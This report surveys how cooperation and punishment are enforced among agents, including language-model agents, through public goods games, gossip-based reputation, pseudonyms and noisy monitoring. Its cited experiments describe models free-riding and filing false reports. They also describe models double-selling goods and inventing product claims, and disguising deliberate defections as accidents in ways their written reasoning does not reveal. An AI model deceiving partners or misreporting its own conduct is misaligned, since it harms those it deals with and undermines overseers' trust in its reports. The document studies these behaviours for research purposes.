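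Suppose five agents agree to put one token each into a common fund every round. The fund doubles the tokens and divides them equally, so each token returns 0.4 to every agent. An agent that keeps its token gains 0.6, and each of the others loses 0.4.

One of five agents breaks the agreement, and each of the other four has one chance to sanction the deviator. A sanction takes 1 from the punisher and 3 from the deviator. We assume that a single sanction makes the deviator contribute in every later round.

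| Later rounds | Gain to each honest agent from compliance | Net result for the punisher | Result for an agent that lets another punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

With two rounds left, a sanction that costs 1 would gain the four honest agents 3.2 in total, or 0.8 each. Any agent that paid for it alone would lose 0.2, so nobody volunteers. If the four split the cost equally, each would come out 0.55 ahead.

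With five rounds left, an agent that was sure nobody else would punish should do it, but each would rather wait for another. Suppose each punishes with the same probability p. In equilibrium, punishing and waiting must be worth the same:

1 = 2 × (1 − (1 − p)³).

The expression in the outer brackets is the chance that at least one of the other three punishes. The solution is p ≈ 0.21, so all four hold back about 40% of the time. They could avoid this by deciding in advance who will punish.

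Punishment is also wasteful. The sanction destroys 4 tokens, while each round of compliance creates only 1, so the group, including the deviator, gains only if more than four rounds remain. A threat avoids this loss if nobody has to carry it out.

Paying for enforcement in advance doesn't remove the temptation to free-ride. *Sanctioning by Institution, Skepticism of Punisher and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Huhh, 2018) models players who copy whoever earns the most. Those who contribute to the common fund and also pay for a sanctioning institution earn less than those who only contribute, so the payers die out. They can survive if they contribute to the fund only to the extent that others in their team have paid for the institution, and if punishment is neither too harsh nor too expensive.

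### People punish more than theory predicts

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested agreements and sanctions among people who shared a limited resource, as fishers share a fishing ground. Some groups could only talk, either once or repeatedly. Others could only pay to sanction each other, and a third set could talk once and then sanction each other repeatedly. Both talk and sanctions have repeatedly increased cooperation in laboratory experiments, although standard theory predicts that neither should help.

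Talk may even be more useful than penalties. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a later experiment by Ostrom and others, in which people moved avatars around a screen to harvest a shared resource.

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied punishment among people who had made no agreement with each other. In the version of their game that later researchers often use, four people receive 20 tokens each round and decide how many to put in a common fund, where each token returns 0.4 to every member. They then see what the others gave and can pay 1 token to take 3 from any of them. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), which compares language models with this human data, reports that people gave about 3 tokens in the final round without punishment and 15.2 with it. In Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, many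 people paid to punish even though the groups changed every round and they couldn't benefit from any improvement in the people they had punished.

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter reported in 2008 that some people punish those who contribute the most rather than free-riders, and that this is much more common in some societies than in others. One explanation is that free-riders are taking revenge on cooperators who punished them earlier. Where people often punish high contributors, punishment no longer disciplines free-riders.

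### Language models choose between two institutions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would also pay for enforcement. They adapted an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which many people first preferred a group without sanctions, but participants gradually moved to one that allowed them.

Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds, each with three steps:

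1. Each agent joined either a sanctioning institution or a sanction-free one.
2. It received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. Each institution multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among them.
3. It received another 20 tokens. In the sanctioning institution, it could spend 1 token to give another member 1, as a reward, or to take 3 away, as a punishment.

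Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if all seven contribute everything, and 40 if nobody contributes anything. The prompts gave the agents no goal. The agents couldn't talk, so they had no agreements to break. They received new labels every round, so none could build a reputation.

The first four models in the table are conventional. The other five are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering.

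| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning institution | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
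| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| People (Gürerk and others) | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | near 0% in the final rounds | 1.66 | not given |

All the conventional models sustained cooperation. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini gradually left the sanctioning institution and stopped contributing. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort switched between cooperating and free-riding, but each had only one run, compared with five for the others. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing roughly half its tokens whatever happened, so it was rigid but did not free-ride.

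We can learn little from the conventional models' success about whether they would punish a cheat. People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. GPT-4o also had little reason to punish, because it played only with copies of itself, and they all gave more than 5 tokens.

The payoffs also show that the reasoning models didn't always struggle because they refused to enforce. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but each token spent on punishment destroys 4 in total. Agents that contribute 12.6 tokens on average should earn about 47.5 before any punishment. At high effort, o3-mini earned 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed. The gap implies that each agent spent about 2.6 tokens a round on punishment, more than in any other model's groups.

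Piedrahita and colleagues varied the payoffs and the wording for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, with one run per variation. Llama kept cooperating and o1-mini kept free-riding, though o1-mini's rate of free-riding fell from 69% to 46% when the researchers described the game as a community project.

### Does reasoning lead to the selfish answer?

Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models more likely to make choices that are rational for the individual but harm the group. The models' explanations partly support this. When deciding how much to give, o1-mini cited free-riding in 28% of its explanations and game-theoretic equilibrium in 36%, compared with 0.1% and 4% for the conventional models. But the reasoning and conventional models also differed in size, maker and training.

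In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) made a closer comparison by pairing models from the same company. In one game, four players decide once whether to contribute to a fund that doubles their money. In another, the model sees one player fail to cooperate with another and can pay to punish the offender. The researchers ran each game 100 times per model.

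| Model without reasoning → with reasoning | Contributed | Punished on another's behalf |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23% → 0% | 95% → 100% |

With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet punished on others' behalf more often, and its contributions fell only from 99% to 93%. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o reason in 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. This is good evidence that reasoning reduced contributions in models of that generation.

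The selfish-equilibrium explanation doesn't fit the punishment results. In a one-time game, an agent that cares only about its own payoff neither contributes nor punishes, but DeepSeek-R1 never contributed and always paid to punish. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were also willing to pay to punish. Each model watched one player divide 30 points with another and could give up as many as 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. All four punished unfair divisions more often than people did and were less sensitive to the cost. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were more sensitive to cost than the other two, which fits a weaker version of the explanation.

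These models may have given the answer that a familiar moral question seems to call for. They may also have recognised the public goods game and recalled the textbook solution. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that a model is likely to know the game from its training data. If models respond in these ways, free-riding depends partly on how an experimenter describes the game, which would also explain why o1-mini contributed more to a "community project".

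Models without reasoning don't always punish usefully either. Teo ran a game like Fehr and Gächter's with Qwen 2.5, a family of conventional models from 2024, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. At every size, agents contributed less in the final round when they could punish, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Three of the mid-sized models punished high contributors more than low ones, while the largest did the opposite. Agents were hardly more likely to punish in the round after being punished, so the punishment wasn't revenge. The amounts are uncertain because the software counted any answer it couldn't read as zero.

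Results also vary between companies' models. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of twelve agents decided how much to give one another. When agents could also pay to punish, Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources.

Evidence from newer models is mostly about contributions, as in Shi and colleagues' common-fund game, where GPT-5 broke its promises far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, in which cooperation varied 48-fold across 25 models and collapsed in the last round of games with a known end. Backward reasoning would produce that collapse, but the variation between models shows that greater capability doesn't lead them all to the same behaviour. These studies don't show whether current models would pay to punish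 a cheat in a long-running group.

### Adding agents that always punish

A designer who can't rely on agents to volunteer to punish can program some to do it. Brafman and Tennenholtz's *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (1996) gives the example of a warehouse where robots from several designers share tools and must return them after use. One designer programs some of its robots to punish any robot that breaks the rule, makes the programming unchangeable and tells everyone about it.

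Brafman and Tennenholtz use a prisoner's dilemma to work out how many punishers are needed. Each player gains 2 if both cooperate and loses 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 10 and the other player loses 10. The rule is to cooperate. Agents meet in random pairs, and punishers learn who has broken the rule and defect against them.

A rule-breaker gains 8 more than it would by cooperating when it meets an ordinary agent, and loses 7 when it meets a punisher. If f is the share of punishers among the agents it meets, breaking the rule doesn't pay when

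7f > 8(1 − f), or f > 8/15.

With the payoffs used at the start of this report, the gain and the loss are both 1, so more than half of these agents have to be punishers. Fewer are needed if the punishment is harsher. If meeting a punisher reduced the rule-breaker's payoff by 32 instead of 7, one in five would be enough to remove its gain. The calculation leaves out what a rule-breaker gains before the punishers find out about it.

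If the threat works, the punishers never have to punish, because a designer who knows about them and wants the best payoff will build a robot that returns its tools. Fixed programming also makes the threat credible, as it did for DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents, which couldn't skip a punishment that lowered their own payoff.

Deterrence depends on opponents knowing about the punishers and calculating correctly. Language models that misread a rule or miscalculate a payoff will break rules even when they gain nothing by it, so the punishers will have to act and somebody will have to bear the cost. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) assigned roles to agents, including "moralists", who cooperate and also punish. When the prompt stated that a sanction cost the punisher 1 and took 6 from the target, the moralist role spread to the whole population. When the prompt gave no figures,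 defectors took over by the second round of selection.

A platform can also punish violators itself and ask agents only to report them. Reporting requires little of an agent, which reduces second-order free-riding but also makes false reports easy. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated social media marketing, competing chatbots and a shared fishery. Half of the agents were copies of Qwen3-Next-80B that the researchers had trained on bad advice or insecure code unrelated to these tasks. When any report led to the target's removal, these agents filed false reports against competitors in the marketing and chatbot simulations, and honest agents disappeared there almost as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishery, the same agents reported mostly accurately, probably because overfishing by others hurt them too.

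Removing agents that filed false reports discouraged abuse, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. The most reliable of the five systems Ye and Steinhardt tested weighted each agent's reports by that agent's past accuracy and lowered the weight further with each false report. It came first or second in eleven of twelve combinations of setting and opponent. In one version of the formula, a new agent's weight is 0.67, and falls to 0.33 after one false report and 0.17 after two.

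## Does a public record keep agents honest with strangers?

An agent that breaks an agreement with a partner it will never meet again has nothing to fear from that partner, but later partners may punish it. Economists call this community enforcement, after a 1992 paper by Michihiro Kandori.

Kandori showed that a group can deter cheating between strangers without keeping a record. An agent that has been cheated starts cheating its later partners, they do the same, and the cheating eventually reaches the agent that started it. In a small group of patient agents, this threat can keep everyone honest. But honest agents suffer too, and a single mistake can set off the same collapse. With a record, agents can direct the punishment at the cheat, which is the idea behind indirect reciprocity.

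Researchers often study this with the donation game. A donor can give up 1 point so that a recipient gets 5. On its next turn, the donor becomes the recipient and depends on a different agent's help. Suppose donors help only agents with a clean record. Helping then means losing 1 point now and gaining 5 on the next turn, so a clean record is worth keeping if 5δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.2.

### Which refusals should count against an agent?

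Image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998, raises an agent's score for helping and lowers it for refusing, whoever the recipient was. Standing, an older rule from the economist Robert Sugden, counts a refusal against the agent only if the recipient had a good record.

Suppose agent A has refused to help an honest partner, and its record shows this. Agent B must decide whether to help A. B then has a 0.8 probability of needing help from agent C, which helps only agents with a good record.

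| B's choice | Points now | Expected total under image scoring | Expected total under standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help A | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Refuse A | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Under image scoring, if A has cheated and B refuses to help A, B gets a bad record and C then refuses to help B. B does better to help A, so A loses nothing by having cheated. C's threat to refuse B isn't credible either, because refusing B would give C a bad record too. Standing solves this by not counting B's refusal against B. Refusing A then saves B a point, so B has no reason to leave the punishment to others.

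Standing requires a more detailed record that shows the recipient's reputation at the time of each refusal. If B refuses A after hearing that A cheated, and C hasn't heard this, C will mistake B for a cheat. The rule also gives an agent that refuses an honest partner a reason to call that partner a cheat.

### Can agents build a record themselves?

Agents also have to agree on what a good or bad mark means. In 2021, Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues trained simple reinforcement-learning agents to both assign marks and decide how to treat marked agents. The agents often settled on conventions that didn't support cooperation. Including some agents with fixed behaviour helped, as did rewarding strategies that would do well against copies of themselves. Also in 2021, Kevin McKee and colleagues gave agents in another model a built-in motivation to have a good reputation, and groups of these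 agents learned to take turns at shared work. Neither study shows that purely selfish agents would reliably build a useful record on their own.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ALIGN, a system that uses language models' existing ability to interpret praise and criticism. Nine copies of a model play 36 donation games, so that every pair meets once and each agent is the donor four times. After each game, the recipient posts a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and every agent can read it.

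The agents are told in the prompt to care only about their own total. They are usually also told that the game never ends and that each turn counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, which works like a δ of 0.99. The last two columns of the table show results with one of these instructions changed. The figures show how often donors helped, averaged over five runs.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, δ = 0.1 |
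|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, not thinking | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have followed. Gossip increased cooperation in all eight, whereas Tewolde and colleagues found only weak effects of reputation in their games. DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode and o4-mini behaved almost exactly as theory predicts, helping when a good record was worth having and almost never when the game had a known end or δ was below 0.2. The last column has the kind of low-δ test that Tewolde and colleagues didn't run.

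The results also suggest that the reasoning models in Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment contributed so little partly because they couldn't earn a reputation. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, helped in nearly every game with gossip, even when helping didn't raise its payoff, so its high score isn't good evidence that its record influenced its choices.

The prompts made the incentives unusually clear. Zhu and colleagues told agents that others would see the messages and might treat them differently as a result, and explained how to look for an equilibrium. When they removed the explanation of equilibrium, the two strongest models still cooperated in every game, while Kimi-K2's cooperation rate fell to 46%. The experiment shows that some models can respond to a reputation incentive when someone points it out, but not that they would notice one in ordinary work.

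The researchers also replaced the written gossip with a 0 or a 1. When the prompt didn't explain these signals, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98% to 20%. One explanation it generated was that signals without an agreed meaning could not enforce reciprocity. When the prompt defined 1 as good and 0 as bad, cooperation rose to 99%. Without a definition, the agents didn't reliably agree on what the signals meant, a problem that ordinary language largely avoided.

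### Choosing whom to deal with

ALIGN pairs agents at random. If agents can choose their partners, they can drop a cheat without refusing it help. This avoids the problem with image scoring, because dropping a partner doesn't have to add a refusal to the agent's own record.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested one such system, RepuNet, in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems). After each meeting, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner and scores it from −1 to 1. The agent can then gossip about the partner and decide whether to stay connected to it.

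The main experiments used 20 copies of GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, in three settings. The first was a prisoner's dilemma, and the second was a voluntary energy-saving programme. The third involved an explicit agreement. One agent proposed how to split the proceeds of an investment, and another could accept and put in money. The money doubled, and the first agent then either kept to the agreed split or broke it. The table shows the cooperation rate in the last five rounds.

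| What agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Agreed split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Scores only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The scores made a large difference, but gossip added only two to four percentage points beyond that. Without gossip, each agent's scores came only from its own dealings. Most of the improvement therefore came from agents remembering their own partners, which is closer to direct reciprocity than to a public record. In the energy-saving setting, about 90% of the gossip was positive, so agents didn't often use it to warn each other.

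Ren and colleagues also told some of the agents to put the group's welfare first, which gave the others cooperative agents to connect with. None of the four conditions kept the scores but removed the choice of partners, so the experiment can't show how much that choice contributed.

### When agents know whom to distrust

An accurate record is useful only if agents act on it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) separates having an accurate record from acting on it. Five agents negotiate over 20 projects in turn. Each project has five issues with four options each, and a deal needs four of the five votes. One agent secretly wants every negotiation to fail, but there is always a deal that the other four could accept and pass without the saboteur's vote.

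After each negotiation, every agent updates a private trust score for each of the others. The scores are its only memory of earlier negotiations. In one of the three methods tested, the agent counts good and bad actions and a formula calculates the score. In its simplest form, the formula is

trust = (good actions + 1) / (good actions + bad actions + 2).

A stranger therefore starts at 0.5, and an agent with one good action and four bad ones has a score of about 0.29.

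The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both from 2025. When two of the honest agents were hard bargainers, the saboteur had the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth negotiation. But the scores alone didn't significantly increase the number of agreements for either model. The table shows Grok's results in groups with one hard bargainer, and its ranges cover the three scoring methods.

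| What Grok agents received | Negotiations that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Trust scores | 35.5% to 45.0% |
| Trust scores and advice on using them | 58.0% to 68.5% |
| The same advice, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| The same advice, with random scores | 55.5% |

The advice could have helped agents form better scores as well as use them. To check this, Sarker and colleagues took the scores that agents had formed without advice and gave them to agents that had it. Agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, so the unadvised agents had useful information they weren't using. Advice had no clear effect on Gemini, even though its scores were more accurate overall.

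In many of the failed negotiations, a hard bargainer rejected an acceptable deal from an honest agent because it hoped for a better one. The saboteur also voted against the deal, and the two votes blocked it. The hard bargainer usually distrusted the saboteur but almost never realised that the saboteur's opposition made its own vote decisive.

The scores in this experiment are private and rate partners the agents already know, so the result doesn't directly measure how agents use a public record about strangers. It also can't show whether a bad reputation deters misconduct, because the saboteur was trying to make the talks fail and lost nothing when others rejected its proposals.

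### False reports

In ALIGN, only the recipient reports on a donor's choice. If a donor rightly refuses to help a known cheat, the cheat writes the public account of that refusal and has a strong incentive to leave out its own history.

Zhu and colleagues tested two agents that always refused to help, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most of the models, the ordinary agents earned more on average than the two liars. The ordinary agents could compare the public messages with their own experience, and other recipients reported the liars' refusals.

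Models also filed false reports without being told to. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused to help, and Qwen3-235B condemned a donor that had helped it. A group can tolerate a few such errors if each agent has many witnesses, but a newcomer with only one report may suffer badly if that report is false.

In another version, donors could publish their own accounts alongside the recipients' messages. DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode still helped every time and reported this truthfully, and o4-mini helped in 94% of games. But Llama 4 Maverick's cooperation fell from 94% to 15%, and Qwen3-235B's from 69% to zero. Llama's reports were true 15% of the time, as we would expect if it always said it had helped. In one of its explanations, Qwen reasoned that later agents might not know which of two conflicting reports to believe.

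Zhu and colleagues describe the system as generally robust to such lies. That seems too generous, because three of the eight models helped in fewer than a quarter of the games. Being able to lie about their own conduct seems to have made the record much less effective for those models.

### What if a cheat can change its name?

A bad record deters an agent only if the agent can't escape it by changing its name. Under the trust formula above, a cheat with a score of 0.29 could return under a new name and start again at 0.5. Ye and Steinhardt's system of weighted reports has the same weakness, because a new agent's reports count for more than those of an agent that has filed a false report.

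Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). The prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, at δ = 0.8, illustrates their argument. If everyone trusts newcomers, an agent can cheat, change its name and cheat again. It earns 3 points a round instead of 2, for an expected total of 15 instead of 10.

The group can prevent agents from cheating and then changing names by treating newcomers badly. Suppose newcomers are rare, and established agents and newcomers defect against each other during a newcomer's first two rounds. An agent that cheats and changes its name then loses more in those two rounds than it gained by cheating, though one round would not be enough. But honest newcomers go through the same two rounds and expect to lose 1.8 of the 10 points they would otherwise have earned.

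Friedman and Resnick prove that this sort of loss is largely unavoidable when players can freely change their names. In their model, which has many players who occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium supports significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment.

Friedman and Resnick consider two alternatives. The first is a fee for each new name, which would let the group trust newcomers. In the example, the fee would have to be at least 1.25 points, because a cheat has only a 0.8 chance of needing the new name. But a fee also keeps out honest agents that expect to earn little. The second is to give each participant one free name that it can't replace. They describe a way to do this with encryption, without revealing who is behind the name.

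AI agents make the problem worse because an owner can start a new copy under a new name at almost no cost. Attaching the record to the owner would help if the owner couldn't easily change identity too. ALIGN, RepuNet and Sarker and colleagues' experiment don't test this, because every agent in them keeps one name throughout.

### Ratings in simulated marketplaces

Online markets are the most familiar use of a public record. Zhu and colleagues built a small market with six sellers and six buyers, in which low-quality goods were cheaper to produce and buyers always learned what quality they had received. When buyers could post reviews, the share of high-quality goods from DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers in thinking mode rose from 11% to 99%. For GPT-4o mini sellers, the share rose only from 0% to 13%.

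*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a larger second-hand market, where 100 agents listed goods, negotiated and rated each other publicly. After 30 simulated days, the model being tested took control of 20 of the agents for another week. The models tested were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all from 2026, and GPT-OSS-120B from 2025.

The ordinary instructions told agents to list only what they owned and describe it truthfully. All five models still sometimes tried to promise one item to several buyers, 71 times in total. When Wang and colleagues added sales targets and deadlines, the number rose to 107, partly because agents made more deals. The rate also rose, from about 7.8 to 9.9 attempts per hundred deals in which a tested agent was the seller.

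Some of these double promises may have been careless. Sellers could see the offers they had accepted, but nothing marked an item as already taken. But one GPT-5.5 seller noticed "a potential double sale situation which is problematic" and still confirmed both sales of its only tablet.

In a third condition, the researchers told the tested agents to exploit other traders. The share of their sales that closed with a missing or overstated item rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. GPT-5.4's share rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 13.1% to 16.2%. Average earnings per tested agent increased from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from goods the sellers had never owned.

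Public ratings didn't prevent this, but we can't tell how much they helped because the experiment had no comparison market without them. A week also leaves little time for a bad rating to reduce a seller's later sales. Agents did seem to resist unsupported claims about reputation. During the first 30 days, 282 such claims reached other traders, and the researchers recorded no case in which anyone relied on one.

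The ratings were also based on little accurate information, because when a buyer inspected an item, the software returned the quality stored with the seller's listing instead of checking the item itself. Wang and colleagues therefore recalculated the results as if every inspection had revealed a missing or overstated item and the buyer had refused it. Under that assumption, the instruction to exploit others raised average weekly earnings only from $17.65 to $18.18.

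## What if a broken promise is hard to detect?

DeepMind's Diplomacy agents could check every move against an exact contract, but in most negotiations it is harder to tell whether a promise was kept. If a supplier promises to ship goods quickly and they arrive late, the buyer's agent may not know whether the supplier lied or the truck broke down. The agent could mistakenly overlook a broken promise or punish a supplier that kept its word.

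The deterrence condition at the start of this report covers only undetected deviations, which a longer future of interaction can make up for. False accusations are a different problem because they lead to punishment even when everyone is honest.

### Why permanent punishment fails

Suppose two agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.8 but learn their scores only at the end. After each round, both see whether an alarm has gone off. The alarm goes off with probability q = 0.9 after a deviation and with probability e = 0.1 if both agents keep the agreement.

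Under grim trigger, the first alarm ends cooperation for good. Over ten rounds, two honest agents have a 65% chance of at least one false alarm. They could instead defect for a fixed number of rounds after each alarm and then resume cooperating.

A deviation still gains 1 point, but it also raises the chance of punishment from e to q. This adds an expected loss of (q − e) times the loss from one punishment. The threat of punishment deters deviation only if this expected loss is at least 1 point.

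| Length of punishment | Expected total for each honest agent | Expected cost of one deviation | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 9.63 | 0.59 | No |
| 2 rounds | 9.37 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 3 rounds | 9.18 | 1.31 | Yes |
| Permanent | 8.57 | 2.29 | Yes |

Two rounds of punishment are just enough to deter cheating, and a longer punishment would needlessly lower honest agents' scores. If the alarm goes off as often for honest agents as for cheats, the factor q − e is zero and no punishment, however severe, deters anyone.

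Under tit-for-tat, a single mistake can start the alternating retaliation described earlier. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives two fixes: tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, and generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after a defection. According to *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), forgiveness does well in noisy games but fails when cooperation is worth too little or when exploiters dominate the population.

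### Punishing partners that everyone believes are innocent

The idea of punishing for a limited time when signals are noisy goes back to *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984). The paper models a cartel whose members agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output. A low price may mean that a rival produced too much, or only that demand was weak.

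The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then restrict output again. A firm that produces a little extra earns more now but makes a return to competition more likely. In equilibrium, these two effects cancel, so no firm gains by producing more.

This means no firm ever cheats in the model, and weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this and punish anyway. If they ignored low prices because they trusted each other, each could safely overproduce, and the trust would no longer be justified. The threat of a price war is credible because each firm's output during one is its best response to what the others produce.

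In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and a price war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one price war a year. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for an American rail freight cartel in the 1880s. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) later showed that the best arrangements in this model can be just as simple, with only two levels of output and a rule for when to switch between them.

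An outsider who sees AI agents punishing each other therefore can't conclude that one of them cheated or that their agreement has failed.

### Forgiveness gives cheats an excuse

People are slower to punish a defection when they know it may be an accident. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. In the main games, the software reversed each choice with a probability of 1/8. When cooperation could be an equilibrium, players cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. The strategies that earned the most in the games with errors did not punish a first defection.

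It also helps to know what a partner meant to do. In *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015), people cooperated more when they could see the intention behind each noisy action. In practice, an agent usually has only its partner's word. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), people could state their intended action. Most messages were honest, though most people lied at least once. The messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high and reduced it when the returns were lower.

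*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) reports a similar test with Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model from 2025. Pairs of agents played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and the software reversed 10% of their moves. Agents with neutral instructions tended to fall into lasting retaliation when they couldn't talk. When they could talk, their chance of cooperating again after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%.

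Other agents were told to deceive and broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. Some passed off deliberate defections as accidents. This didn't work well for long against a single partner, who could stop cooperating.

Deception worked much better in a group of four that shared an apple harvest. Each agent could pick apples or spend its turn cleaning up waste, which kept the apples growing for everyone. When the agents could send messages, the earnings of one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones rose from 3.76 to 7.13 points a round, while the earnings of each of the others fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceptive agent had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it picked apples. The others couldn't punish it without letting the harvest fail for themselves too.

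The wording of the deceptive agents' private reasoning didn't distinguish deliberate defections from accidental ones, so reading it would not have exposed the deception. A classifier using the model's internal activations separated the two perfectly. But Tirapongprasert and colleagues took those activations just before the model named its move, so the classifier may have detected the choice to defect rather than an intention to deceive. An outside negotiating partner wouldn't normally have access to either the reasoning or the activations.

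### Penalties based on complaints

A marketplace has a similar problem when it can't check what sellers claim. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated such a marketplace, with language models as merchants that wrote product listings and competed for buyers. Each merchant saw some of its product's true attributes and could add others. The misconduct was inventing attributes, such as "waterproof", which means making a false statement rather than breaking an agreement.

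The tests used Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2024 and 2025. Under competitive pressure, 43% to 93% of the claims that merchants added were false, even when they were instructed to be honest. This is partly because one prompt told merchants that beating competitors was their only objective, and another told them to ignore generic disclaimers.

The platform sees only the rate of complaints, D:

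D = p_det × H + p_false × (1 − H) + random noise.

Here H is the harm from false claims, which grows with the share of invented attributes and the number of buyers the seller reaches. A misled buyer complains with probability p_det and a satisfied buyer with probability p_false, so the formula accounts for both misled buyers who stay silent and satisfied buyers who complain.

Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which buyers' demand depends on. After each round, the platform updates it:

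new r = r + ρ(1 − r) − P.

The term ρ(1 − r) lets a damaged reputation recover gradually, and P is the penalty. If the penalty were simply proportional to complaints, P = cD, an honest seller's reputation would settle at about 1 − c × p_false/ρ, because honest sellers also receive some complaints. A penalty harsh enough to deter liars would therefore hurt honest sellers too.

Yang and colleagues' alternative, called CARP, is

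P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The platform ignores complaint rates up to a tolerance τ, which is slightly above the rate for honest sellers. In the paper, τ is 7.5%, so a seller with a 5% complaint rate pays nothing, while one with a 10% rate pays for the 2.5 percentage points above the tolerance.

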